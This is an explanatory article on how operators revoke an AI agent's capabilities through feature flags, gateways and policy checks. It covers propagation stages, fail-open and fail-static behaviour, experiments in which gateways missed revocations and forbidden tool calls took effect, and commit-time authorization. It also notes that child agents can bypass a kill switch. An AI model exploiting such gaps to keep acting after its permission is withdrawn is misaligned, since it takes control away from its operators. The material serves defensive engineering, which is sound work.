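# When a revoked AI agent capability stops working, and what the agent may do when the flag service is unreachable

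## How flags switch an agent's capabilities on and off

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next one. The company that runs the agent (its operator) decides which kinds of action the agent may take. Each kind, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, is a capability. Operators want to add and withdraw capabilities while agents are running, and they commonly do this with feature flags. A feature flag is a named setting that a program reads as it runs to decide whether something is on or off. An operator changes the setting on a web page, without editing the agent's code or installing a new version.

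An agent may not stop as soon as someone turns off a flag on a web page. The change has to pass through several pieces of software, and any of them can be slow, out of date or disconnected.

### Tool calls and sessions

A language model only produces text, so it cannot issue a refund by itself. To let the model act, the operator's program includes a list of tools in its requests to the model. A tool is a function with a name, a description and usually some arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes issuing refunds for a lost order as an example. A tool call is a request in the model's reply to run one of these functions.

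The model only requests an action and "never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The operator's program reads the tool name and arguments from the reply, runs the database query or makes the payment, and sends the result back with the conversation so far. The model replies with another tool call or a final answer, and the cycle repeats until the tool calls stop. A session is one continuous run of this loop on a task and can last from seconds to days.

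A refund request must pass through the operator's own software before any money moves, so the operator can refuse it there. This doesn't work for a few tools, such as web search, that Anthropic runs on its own servers, because the operator's program usually sees those calls only after they have finished. The operator can leave such a tool out of a request but cannot inspect each call before it runs. OpenAI also warns that a single reply can contain several tool calls, so a program may still have several calls to run when a flag changes.

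### Why operators put capabilities behind flags

Web developers used feature flags long before anyone applied them to agents. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes them as a way to change what a system does without changing its code. The simplest flag is an "if" statement that runs the new code when the flag is on and the old code when it is off. Companies accumulate many flags. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports more than 56,000 at the delivery company DoorDash, across 623 code repositories.

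Two of the uses Hodgson describes apply to agents almost unchanged. The first is staged release, in which a team turns a feature on for perhaps 1% of users, compares them with everybody else, and widens the group if nothing goes wrong. The second is the kill switch, a flag that stays in place indefinitely so that operators can quickly shut off part of a system. A kill switch has to be a setting that the running program reads, because one that required a new software release would be of little use in an emergency.

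The kill switches Hodgson describes mostly reduce load, such as when a busy online shop turns off its recommendations panel to keep the checkout working. In an agent, the capability itself is more likely to be the problem. *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling*, part of AWS's guidance on building agents, calls it disproportionate to take a whole agent offline because one feature misbehaves, and recommends disabling only that feature. AWS warns that switching off a capability can make the agent fail if nobody has decided what it should do without that capability.

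AI Engineer's *Agents Need Feature Flags* (2026), a conference talk by the backend engineer Sachin Gupta, describes what such flags might control. A tool-access flag decides whether the agent may call a tool that already exists in the code. Gupta demonstrates this by switching off email in the middle of a conversation, after which the agent offers to draft the message and copy it to the clipboard. An autonomy-level flag decides how much the agent may do without a person. Gupta's lowest setting, "suggest", leaves the action to a human. Under "auto-approve", despite its name, the agent prepares the action and a human confirms it with one click. "Auto-execute" removes the confirmation. Moving an agent from auto-execute back to suggest also withdraws a capability, because the agent can no longer act without confirmation, even though it keeps all its tools.

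Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a switch of this sort. In its "auto mode", an automated check reviews the agent's actions, so the user no longer has to approve each one. Anthropic offered the mode to Team customers first, and Enterprise and API customers were to follow within days, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. From 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, while Enterprise customers were to get an email warning before the change applied to them. An organisation's administrators can disable auto mode with one line in their central settings, which works like a feature flag.

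### The flag service and the local copy

The flag service stores flag values and sends them to running programs. The *Glossary* of OpenFeature, an open standard for feature flags, calls it a flag management system and defines it as the source of truth for flag values and rules. The operator's web page is an interface to this system.

If a program contacted the flag service every time it needed a value, the delays would add up. Cloudflare's *Introducing Flagship* (2026), which announces the company's own flag service, points out that each such request holds up every user request that depends on it. Vendors therefore supply a software library, usually called an SDK (software development kit), which runs inside the operator's program and keeps a copy of the flag values. LaunchDarkly, which sells a flag service, documents the usual arrangement. When the program starts, the SDK fetches the current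 values and holds them in memory. It then receives changes over an open connection (streaming) or asks for them at intervals (polling). Each time the program checks a flag, the SDK answers from memory.

Programs on Cloudflare's network may run only for a single request and have no lasting memory to keep a copy in, so Cloudflare's service stores the copy at the Cloudflare location that handles the request. The program still reads a nearby copy, and the official record is somewhere else.

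A flag's value is stored in at least two places, the flag service and the copy that the agent's program reads. The two values usually match, but when they differ, what the agent can do depends on the copy. By default, LaunchDarkly's copy never expires, so the values can differ for as long as the program runs without receiving an update. If the SDK has no copy, for instance because it could not reach the service at start-up, the check returns a default value written in the program's code.

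### The enforcement point

A flag value has no effect until some component acts on it. NIST's *PEP*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes a policy enforcement point as the part of a system that enforces decisions when somebody requests access to a protected object. It separates this from the decision point, which makes the decisions. For an agent, the enforcement point is the component that allows or refuses a tool call.

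The check commonly sits in one of two places. Gupta puts it in software around the agent's loop, which looks up a tool's flag immediately before running the tool. Amazon puts it in a gateway, a separate server that every tool call must pass through. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) stresses that this control operates outside the agent's code, so a security team can change what an agent may do without the developers' help.

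In AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a rule permits refunds below $1,000, so the gateway allows a test call for $500 and refuses one for $2,000. The gateway also refuses anything that no rule permits. An operator can turn refunds off entirely by adding a rule that forbids the refund tool, because a forbidding rule always overrides a permitting one. AWS's *Common policy patterns* gives the text of that rule and of a broader version that names no tool and so blocks every tool call at the gateway. Operators use these policies for the same purpose as feature flags, though they aren't feature flags in the narrow sense.

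An instruction in the model's prompt not to issue refunds is not an enforcement point, because the payment function will still run if the model calls it. Removing the refund tool from the list before the next request to the model is better, but it does not stop a call the model has already made. Gupta therefore advises checking the flag before each execution, and adds that any agents the first one starts must go through the same layer. Otherwise a child agent can call the tool directly and bypass the kill switch.

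### A refund agent, switched off at 10:00

For example, a customer-service agent at an online shop runs a session from 08:30 to 12:30. It makes one tool call every 2 seconds, or 1,800 an hour. Most calls look up orders and customer records, but one in ten issues a refund, which makes 180 refunds an hour, or one every 20 seconds. The flag agent_refunds_enabled controls the refund tool and is on when the session begins.

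At 10:00 the operator notices that the agent is refunding customers who should get nothing, and switches the flag off. The agent has by then issued 270 refunds. Suppose that the latest went out at 09:59:50, so that the next is due at 10:00:10, and that the new value takes three seconds to arrive. If all goes well, the change travels like this:

1. At 10:00:00 the operator clicks. The flag service records the new value, "off", and the web page shows it.
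2. The flag service sends the change outward. LaunchDarkly's service streams it to every connected SDK, while Cloudflare's copies it across the company's network within seconds.
3. At 10:00:03 the SDK in the agent's program replaces "on" with "off" in its local copy. The session carries on as before, and the model still has the refund tool on its list.
4. At 10:00:10 the model replies with a tool call for a refund.
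5. The enforcement point looks up agent_refunds_enabled in the local copy, finds "off", and does not run the payment function.
6. The program sends the model a message that refunds are unavailable, in the place where the result would have gone. The model can then tell the customer so, or hand the case to a person.

After the click, the shop issues no refunds. This doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, because ordinary software refuses the payment after the model requests it.

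### Two questions about the switch

This outcome depends on every step in the list. If the program had looked up the flag only once, at 08:30, the change at 10:00:03 would not have affected the session. If the copy had not updated by 10:00:10, the call at that time would have gone through. A three-second update is also optimistic for some products. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, Claude Code picks up an administrator's changes when it starts and then once an hour. The first question is therefore when an agent loses a capability after an operator switches it off. "Off" could mean that the service has recorded the change, that the copy has changed, or that refunds can no longer take effect, and these can happen at very different times.

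The second question is what the enforcement point should do when step 2 fails. Suppose the network between the flag service and the agent's program breaks at 09:55. The operator clicks to turn refunds off at 10:00. The service records the change and the web page shows refunds as off, but the local copy still reads "on" when the model requests a refund at 10:00:10.

The questions belong together because a lack of updates doesn't establish whether a flag has changed. If no update has arrived for ten minutes, the flag may be unchanged, or someone may have changed it and the message was lost. The local copy looks the same in both cases. Even when the agent detects a dropped connection, it cannot determine from that what the operator has done since.

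Engineers have names for the possible responses. A fail-closed enforcement point refuses the action when it cannot check permission. A fail-open one allows the action when it cannot check permission. A fail-static one continues with the last known value when it cannot check permission. (Cloudflare's term for continuing on old data is "fail stale", according to sysdesign-wiki, a wiki on system design.)

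In the refund example, a fail-open enforcement point and a fail-static one both pay out at 10:00:10, the fail-static one because the last known value was "on". If the operator had switched refunds off at 09:50, before the network broke, the fail-static one would keep refusing refunds, but the fail-open one would start allowing them again. A fail-closed one would refuse in both cases, but it would also refuse every legitimate refund once it treats contact as lost.

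One product can show all of these behaviours. If Claude Code cannot fetch its central settings at start-up, it normally fails static by using the copy from the last successful fetch, except for a few values that it holds back until the server confirms them. On a machine that has never fetched the settings, it normally starts without them and shows a warning in interactive sessions. This is fail-open for those settings, although any policy stored on the machine still applies. Administrators can make Claude Code fail closed by turning on an option that makes it exit when the fetch fails. Anthropic advises them to check first that their network allows the connection, because otherwise their developers cannot start the program.

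## What has to happen before a revocation is in force

When the operator of the refund agent turned refunds off, the change had to reach only one program with one local copy. A large company may send its agents' tool calls through many gateways, with relay servers between the gateways and the flag service. A change can then reach some gateways but not others.

A revocation is in force when every enforcement point refuses the capability and the capability's effects have stopped. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) turns this into a test by dividing the revocation's path into six stages. The paper covers permissions that an agent holds at its tool gateways, not feature flags, but the path is much the same.

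### Six stages

- C0, issuer committed: the issuer, which is the system with authority over the permission, records the revocation. For a feature flag this is the flag service.
- C1, queued: the sending system puts a signed message about the change in a queue that survives a crash.
- C2, transport acknowledged: the receiver, a relay responsible for a group of gateways, confirms that the message has arrived.
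- C3, persisted: the receiver checks the message and stores it permanently.
- C4, gateway enforced: every gateway stores an instruction to refuse the capability and sends back a receipt with the time at which it did so.
- C5, effect prevented: for a stated period, no action that the revocation should have stopped takes effect through any of the gateways.

Small systems merge some of these. In the refund example, the SDK is the receiver, and the enforcement point reads the SDK's copy before each refund. The update at 10:00:03 therefore comes close to C4, but falls short because the SDK keeps its copy only in memory. If the program restarts while the flag service is unreachable, the "off" value is lost and the check returns the default value.

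The propagation delay runs from C0 until the last gateway reaches C4. If C0 is at 10:00:00 and three gateways start refusing at 10:00:03, 10:00:05 and 10:04:00, the delay is four minutes.

C5 can come later still, because a gateway acts before the commit point. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places the commit point at the step that a tool can no longer undo by itself, such as the request that captures a payment. Suppose a gateway allows a refund at 09:59:59 and begins refusing refunds at 10:00:03, and the payment company pays out at 10:00:05. The refund goes out even though the gateway is already enforcing the revocation. Work that the agent has already queued or handed to another agent can get through in the same way.

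### The completion formula

Liu and colleagues combine the stages in one formula. Let e be a permission: a certain issuer lets a certain agent call a certain tool, within set limits and until an expiry time. Let G(e) be the set of all gateways that may accept this permission, and let W be the observation window, the period during which somebody checks for effects. Then:

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) ∧ ∀g ∈ G(e): [C4(g, e) ∧ C5(g, e, W)]

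The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∀g ∈ G(e) means "for every gateway g in the set". In words, a revocation is complete for a given window if and only if the issuer has recorded it, every gateway enforces it, and no forbidden action took effect through any gateway during that window.

C1, C2 and C3 do not appear. They help an engineer find where a message got stuck, but they don't establish that anything has stopped. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, had a similar limitation. It confirmed every message it delivered, but *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) reports that applications got little use out of these confirmations. Applications needed confirmation that the receiving computer had acted on the message, which only the program there could provide. A C4 receipt provides this confirmation. C5 adds a check that does not rely on the gateway, such as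 reading the payment records.

Web standards also distinguish between accepting a request and completing it. A server that returns the HTTP status code 202 has accepted a request but not finished it, and the HTTP standard published by the RFC Editor calls this response "intentionally noncommittal". *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a now-expired draft standard for logging a user out everywhere, defines the server's success response as meaning that revocation has begun. Confirming that it has finished is optional.

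### Why delivery records are not enough

Liu and colleagues prove that no delivery record, however good, can make C4 and C5 unnecessary. The argument compares two possible runs of the same system, with a monitor that observes everything up to C3 and nothing later.

1. In the healthy run, the issuer records the revocation, the message goes out, and the receiver confirms and stores it. Every gateway then installs the refusal. The agent requests a refund and a gateway denies it.
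2. In the broken run, the same things happen up to the point where the receiver stores the message. The connection from the receiver to one gateway then fails. That gateway still holds the old permission, the agent requests a refund through it, and the refund goes out.
3. The monitor's records are identical in both runs, because the runs differ only after C3. The monitor must therefore give the same verdict in both.
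4. If the verdict is "complete", it is wrong in the broken run. If the verdict is "not complete", the monitor has failed to recognise the healthy run, in which the revocation really did work.

No rule for reading these records can show that refunds have stopped, because the proof assumes nothing about the rule. More detailed records of the first four stages can't show it either, as long as a broken run could also produce them. The proof is a case of a general principle. Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* defines a processor as knowing a fact only if the fact holds in every possible run that would look the same to it. By this definition, someone who sees only C0 to C3 does not know that refunds have stopped.

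Solving this requires an assumption that rules out the broken run, and Liu and colleagues name two. The first is synchrony, meaning that every message reaches its gateway and takes effect within a known time. If that time is 30 seconds, the monitor can wait 30 seconds after C3 and conclude that the gateways are refusing. That conclusion is reliable only if messages meet the time limit, and a broken cable or a wrong firewall setting can make them miss it.

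The second is that gateways fail closed, so that the broken run also ends in a denial. This still takes time, because the gateway must first detect that it has lost contact with its receiver. A lease, which lapses unless renewed, limits that time. The gateway must also test the link that carries revocations, because that link can be down while its links to the agent and the payment company still work.

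### The test with eight gateways

Liu and colleagues then produced the broken run with real software, on 16 machines rented from Amazon. Eight were gateways. The other eight ran Keycloak (an open-source login and access server, used as the issuer), Keycloak's database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that sent the tool calls, and a controller that introduced the fault. Receiver A passed revocations to gateways 1 to 4, and receiver B to gateways 5 to 8.

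The test used 225 calls, each of which would create one file or one database row if a gateway let it through. The researchers counted the files and rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' reports. They ran 30 blocks, each with a normal phase, a fault phase and a recovery phase. In every phase they opened a session in Keycloak, logged it out to revoke the permission, waited for the revocation to spread, and sent all 225 calls. For the fault phase they added a firewall rule that blocked only receiver B's messages to its gateways.

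In the normal phases, the gateways refused every call. In every fault phase, receiver B returned a 202 response and stored the revocation, so C2 and C3 were met, but its four gateways sent no receipts. They allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, which created 56 files and 56 database rows. Receiver A's gateways refused the other 113. Once the researchers removed the firewall rule, receiver B's gateways sent their receipts, and the gateways again refused all 225 calls. Repeating all 30 blocks on a new set of 16 machines gave the same counts.

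Keycloak would not have repaired this by itself. In related tests, it treated a confirmed message as delivered, so a receiver that later requested outstanding messages would not have received that one again.

Of the 225 calls, 112 (49.78%) took effect. The researchers dealt the calls out to the eight gateways in turn, then cut off four gateways that held 112 of them. They had predicted the percentage before the test began. If they had cut off only gateway 5, it would have been 28 of 225, or about 12%. The percentage depends on which gateways they cut off, so it isn't a failure rate. The 60 identical blocks also aren't 60 independent observations of how companies' systems behave, and an operator can't use the test to estimate how often a receiver loses its gateways.

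It does show that a real issuer can report a successful delivery while forbidden actions still take effect, and it places the fault between C3 and C4. The researchers wrote the gateways and the code that connected Keycloak's log-outs to the agent's permissions, but a smaller test on one machine makes it less likely that a quirk of their software caused the result. That test used Open Policy Agent, an independent program for permission decisions, and broke the connection in a different way. Again, 112 of 225 calls took effect.

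### The test with a live agent

The 225 calls were fixed in advance, whereas a real agent reads the result of each call and may retry, switch tools or give up. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a benchmark for agents that use tools, on ten tasks involving files or databases. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. After the agent's first tool call had finished, but before the agent got the result, the researchers revoked its permission and waited until both receivers had verified the message. They did this 20 times with normal delivery and 20 times with the gateways cut off from the revocation.

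| | Normal delivery | Gateways cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls that the gateways allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects on files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The agent made about two further calls per run when the gateways refused them and about 19 when the gateways let them through. The two totals cannot be compared as rates, because an agent whose calls are refused soon runs out of things to try, while one whose calls succeed carries on with its task. They do suggest that a missed revocation does more harm when it comes early in a long task, because the agent still has most of its work to do.

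The model was a small one from 2025. Only 4 of the test's 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation, completed their task correctly. A stronger model would probably produce different numbers of calls and effects. The refusals should carry over better because the gateway issues them, not the model.

### Why gateway receipts are not enough either

Like C3, C4 is too early to declare a revocation complete, even though every gateway has sent a receipt by then. Liu and colleagues tested both stopping rules on eight cases, only one of which was a genuine completion. The C3 rule accepted all eight, seven of them wrongly, and the C4 rule accepted six, five of them wrongly. In three of those five, forbidden calls had got through or taken effect. In the other two, the observation window was still open or evidence about effects was missing.

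The researchers' monitor, which uses the full formula, classified all eight correctly, but this is weak evidence for the monitor because they designed both it and the cases. The C4 rule's errors are more informative, and a late receipt is enough to cause one. If a gateway keeps paying refunds until 10:20 and then sends its receipt, every gateway has reached C4, but 20 minutes of refunds have gone out. The monitor keeps its "violated" verdict. To confirm that refunds have stopped since 10:20, the operator needs a new observation window that starts after that time.

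### Missing gateways, late calls and a page that shows "off"

The formula covers every gateway that may accept the permission, but a monitor can check only the gateways on its list. Suppose the shop added a ninth gateway for the holiday season and nobody registered it. The eight registered gateways send their receipts and issue no refunds, so the monitor reports completion while the ninth keeps issuing them. Liu and colleagues limit their verdict to registered gateways for this reason. An operator can narrow the gap by checking the payment company's records, where refunds from the ninth gateway also appear.

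Operators can fail to check even the machines they know about. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes such a case at a trading firm. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the market, and nobody noticed that the eighth still had the old code. The new code reused a flag that had once activated a discontinued function called Power Peg. On 1 August the flag worked as intended on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth, which sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. This was a software release, not a revocation, and involved no AI agent, but a receipt from each server would have exposed the problem. If a gateway is unregistered, the operator can't tell that its receipt is missing.

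A clean result also covers only the observation window. If the window runs from 10:05 to 10:35, the result does not rule out a refund a minute after it closes. A gateway that has stored its refusal should still refuse at 10:36, but somebody may have turned the flag back on by mistake, or a delayed job may reach the payment company only then.

A window with too few calls also can't show whether a revocation is in force. The refund agent pays out once every 20 seconds, so 15 seconds can pass without a refund even if nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues' monitor therefore requires a result for every expected call. The live agent made no further calls in three of the normal runs, and the researchers did not count these as completed revocations. An operator who can't wait for the agent to try again could send a harmless test refund through each gateway.

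The web page that shows "off" is the simplest of these cases, because it normally displays the flag service's record, which is C0. Even a page that follows the rollout can mislead if it switches to "off" when the rollout starts. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* describes an outage in June 2025. Engineers had prepared a "red button" to disable the faulty part of the system about 25 minutes after the trouble began, and the rollout was complete within 40 minutes. A page that switched to "off" at 25 minutes could have been wrong about some servers for up to 15 minutes.

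A status message close to the action can be wrong too. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, interrupted a 30-second command in a self-built agent program. In all three tries, the program immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and had its effect. At Knight, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened on the day that Power Peg ran. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes a similar problem in five systems that store facts and policies for agents to look up later. None withheld revoked entries in every case, and agents took unsafe actions after retrieving policies marked as revoked.

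An agent's actions can also have legal effects. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes separately logging when an agent's legal authority ends and when its technical access ends. Under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith, unaware of the revocation. If the refund agent can no longer pay but still promises a customer a refund, the shop might owe the money. Checking the payment records would not reveal this.

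### What an operator can say at each stage

When evidence is missing, the accurate answer is that nobody knows yet. Liu and colleagues' monitor has a separate verdict for this, and so does the method that Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose for checking that a withdrawn permission can cause no further effects. Under their rules, the passage of time alone never turns "indeterminate" into success. For the refund agent, the stages support these statements:

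| Latest stage with evidence | What the operator can truthfully say | What may still be happening |
|---|---|---|
| C0, issuer committed | "We have recorded the decision to stop refunds." | Every gateway may still allow refunds. |
| C1, queued | "The message is ready to send, and a crash will not lose it." | Every gateway may still allow refunds. |
| C2, transport acknowledged | "The receiver has confirmed the message." | The receiver may fail before it stores the message or passes it on. |
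| C3, persisted | "The receiver has stored the message." | Any gateway may still hold the old permission. |
| C4, enforced at every gateway | "Every gateway on our list now refuses new refunds." | Refunds that a gateway allowed earlier may still pay out, and an unlisted gateway may allow new ones. |
| C5, effects prevented | "No refund went out through the listed gateways between 10:05 and 10:35." | A refund may go out after 10:35 or through an unlisted gateway. |

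## Checking permission at session start, at each tool call, or when the effect is committed

A gateway that has stored an "off" value stops nothing until some piece of software reads that value before acting. How much an agent can still do after a revocation therefore depends on when the software checks. There are three possible moments:

- At session start: the program reads the flag once, when the session begins, and relies on the answer until the session ends.
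- At each tool call: the enforcement point reads the flag immediately before it runs a tool.
- At commit: the system that makes the effect permanent checks the permission in the same step in which it applies the effect.

### The refund agent under each check

Take the refund agent again, with its 180 refunds an hour and its switch-off at 10:00, and suppose that every check reads the flag's true current value. (A check that reads an outdated copy permits more than the figures below.)

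If the program checks only at session start, it reads "on" at 08:30 and does not check again. At 10:00 the session has two and a half hours left, so the agent can issue up to 180 × 2.5 = 450 more refunds, the first at 10:00:10 and the last at 12:29:50. Only the end of the session limits the number. If the session lasted three days, 70.5 hours would remain and the agent could issue up to 12,690 more refunds.

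With a fresh check at each call, the only refunds that can still go out are those that passed the check before 10:00 but have not yet been paid. If payment follows five seconds after the check, there is at most one, because refunds are 20 seconds apart. Longer delays between check and payment increase the number. A shop that queues each refund for half an hour so that a manager can review it could have 90 waiting when the operator clicks.

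| Moment of the check | Refunds still possible after 10:00 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Session start | Up to 450 | 180 an hour for 2.5 hours |
| Each call, payment 5 seconds later | At most 1 | Refunds are 20 seconds apart |
| Each call, payment after a 30-minute queue | Up to 90 | 180 an hour for half an hour |
| Commit | 0 | Nothing can happen between check and effect |

### The case for a snapshot

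Operators still have reasons to read flags once and keep the answers. This snapshot keeps the same tools available from when the agent plans a task until it finishes. Without it, the refund tool could disappear after the agent has cancelled a customer's order but before it has refunded the money, leaving the customer with neither the goods nor the money. A snapshot also helps with experiments, because a session that switches groups halfway through is hard to count in either group.

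Designers of shared computers faced this dilemma in the 1970s, when they had to decide what should happen if an owner revoked someone's access to a file while they were using it. Letting them finish might be unacceptable if the owner had just realised that the file was sensitive, but cutting them off could badly disrupt their work.

The other reason is the extra processing that a changed tool list causes. Every request to the model contains the list of tools, and most of each request repeats the one before. With prompt caching, model providers keep the processed form of a request's beginning and reuse it if the next request begins in exactly the same way. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*, the tool definitions come first, then the operator's general instructions, then the conversation. A change at one level invalidates the cache for that level and everything after it,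 so if a tool definition changes, the provider has to process the whole conversation again.

Claude Code avoids this where it can. It normally leaves the definitions of tools from outside servers out of the initial list, and the model looks them up as needed. Anthropic says that with this setup, Claude Code keeps the tool list from the first request for the whole conversation, even if a server disconnects.

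The expense is small compared with the benefit of stopping 450 wrong refunds. Anthropic describes it as one slower and more expensive turn, after which the new text is in the cache. The consistency argument is stronger, but it depends on the flag. A snapshot does little harm when the flag tests a new way of searching for orders, but when the flag is a kill switch, a snapshot lets the agent keep making the same mistake. An operator can therefore read experimental flags once per session and kill switches at every call.

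### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

The caching argument also applies only to the list of tools that the model receives. An operator can hide a tool by taking it off that list, or leave the list unchanged and refuse to run the function when the model requests it.

Claude Code uses both methods to deny tools. If a user denies an entire tool, even mid-turn, the model cannot call it from the next request on. If the model can search for tools, as supported models can by default, Claude Code leaves the tool definitions in the request unchanged, which preserves the cache. Otherwise, it removes the denied tool's definition, which invalidates the cache. A narrower rule, such as one that forbids certain shell commands, does not change what the model sees, and Claude Code checks the rule when the model attempts a call.

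Hiding the tool is still useful because a model that sees a refund tool may promise a customer a refund, attempt it, and have to take the promise back. Refusals also use up calls, though only about two per run in Liu and colleagues' test with a live agent. An operator can get much of the benefit of hiding by adding a message to the end of the conversation that refunds are unavailable. The message helps the model plan, but the refusal is still needed to stop the payment. Because the beginning of the request stays the same, the cache remains valid. Claude Code already delivers some other changes this way, such as a new output style.

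### What a tool-list notice enforces

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. A client in the agent's program requests a list of tools from a server and passes it to the model. When the list changes, the server can send the client a notice. According to Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, disabling a tool in MCP's official TypeScript library sends this notice automatically. An operator who disables the refund tool on the server might assume that the notice withdraws it from every agent.

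Under the Model Context Protocol rules for tools, a server that has declared support for notices of tool-list changes "should" send them, which is a weaker requirement than "must". It sends them only to clients that have opened a stream and asked for this kind of notice. A client that receives a notice should treat its stored list as out of date and fetch a new one. If the fetch fails, Model Context Protocol's *Caching* allows the client to keep using the old list, which is a fail-static rule for tool lists.

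Clients may also ignore the notice. In *MCP*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, users complain that notices had no effect mid-session. They mostly wanted new tools to appear, but a client that ignores notices would also leave a withdrawn tool on the list.

Since July 2026, the standard has also required servers to state how long a client may treat a list as fresh. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) proposed this because many clients and servers have trouble keeping a stream open for long, and because a notice doesn't indicate how stable a list is. If the stated time is five minutes, a client that doesn't receive notices may show the model a refund tool for up to five minutes after the server withdrew it. The time is only a hint, and a server can set it much higher, although the Model Context Protocol library for Python caps it at 24 hours.

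If the server refuses the call, the payment does not go through, whatever list the client holds. The standard requires servers to implement access controls, and its July 2026 revision makes checks at each call easier to build. The revision removed protocol-level sessions, so each request is independent (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The request's header contains the tool's name, so a gateway can refuse the call without reading the rest of the message. The agent's own program can still take a snapshot at 08:30, but the protocol no longer provides a session in which a server could store an earlier approval of the agent.

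### Complete mediation

Security engineers have used the term "complete mediation" for checking at every call since 1975. It requires a system to check authority for every access to every object, including during start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance. For an agent, this covers a session that resumes after a failure and a script that retries yesterday's failed refunds. The system must also be able to reliably identify the source of each request.

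Checking takes time, so programmers are tempted to save the result of one check and reuse it. The principle of complete mediation requires them to be sceptical of doing this, and to update saved results systematically whenever somebody's authority changes. A session-start snapshot is a saved result that nobody updates, and in the example it costs the shop 450 refunds. The SDK's local copy of a flag is also a saved result, but the flag service sends it updates.

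*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, applies the principle to agents. It argues that software should decide whether to allow each tool call as it happens, rather than rely on a broad credential from the start of the session. In an ordinary web shop, a customer clicks "refund" and the program carries out that request. In an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents and other agents may all come between the original request and the payment. At 08:30 nobody can list the refunds that the agent will attempt by 12:30, so a check at 08:30 can approve refunds only as a category.

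MCP's guidance on unfinished work follows the same reasoning. A server may give an agent an identifier for stored data, such as a half-filled shopping basket. The server should check the caller's authority each time it receives the identifier, because having the identifier doesn't prove that the caller may still use the basket.

### The gap between check and use

A check at each tool call still leaves a short time in which the operator can revoke permission before the call takes effect. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A faster check makes it less likely but can't rule it out.

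Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured a related gap, between two successive tool calls. An agent may read a file in one call and act on its contents in the next, after somebody has changed the file. They assembled 66 tasks involving banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging, and judged that 56 were vulnerable to this kind of error. They then tried three remedies together: rewording the user's request, watching for risky pairs of calls, and fusing such pairs into a single operation. The share of executed runs with the vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks in 66. Fusing had a larger effect on the gap itself, shortening it from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, because the model no longer had to read the first result before requesting the second call.

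These tests concern changes to files and messages, but the lesson about fusing also applies to withdrawn permissions. Much of the delay in an agent comes from the model's thinking time. A check avoids that delay if it runs after the model has made its request, rather than as a separate step that the model performs.

Human approval can create a much longer gap between the permission check and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this with LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents. LangChain's approval feature pauses the agent until a person approves an action, then runs the action without checking whether the approval still holds. In 23 test runs, circumstances changed during the pause, and LangChain still applied all 28 waiting writes without valid authority. The model could not have prevented this because it had no turn between the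 change and the action. With a final check added, the system refused all 28 writes.

### What commit-time authorization requires

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization. It requires at least one complete and current justification for the exact effect at the commit point.

The emphasis on the exact effect comes from faults in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security notices about faults that had already been fixed in the agents Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval did not cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. For example, a person approved the command on the screen, and the program ran it with details that the screen had left out. In the other five, the approval still applied after a change that should have ended it. One product ran a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy,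 much as a queued refund might go out after 10:00. The notices show that such faults occur, but not how often, since 13 of the 17 concern a single product.

A justification has five parts. For a refund of $80 on order 1042, they might look like this:

| Part | What must hold at the commit point | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is in force and names this effect | Nobody has withdrawn the approval to refund $80 on order 1042 |
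| Premises | The facts behind the approval are still true | The order record is still at version 7, which the approver saw |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps are complete | The warehouse has confirmed the return |
| Binding | The request matches the approval | The request pays $80 on order 1042, not $800 or another order |
| Eligibility | This run of the agent may still act | The operator has not cancelled the run |

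Every policy must require the grant and the binding, while the other three parts are optional. A feature flag that enables refunds is too general to be a grant by itself, but it can serve as one if the system that issues grants derives a separate permission from it for each exact refund.

There are also three conditions on the evidence as a whole. Each required part must appear exactly once (Shape), each must come from a source that the policy trusts for that part (Trusted), and all of them must name the same justification (Coherent). If x stands for the requested effect and the state of the systems at the commit point, a justification J is valid when:

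Valid(x, J) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(grant) ∧ Current(premises) ∧ Ready(dependencies) ∧ Bound(binding) ∧ Eligible(path)

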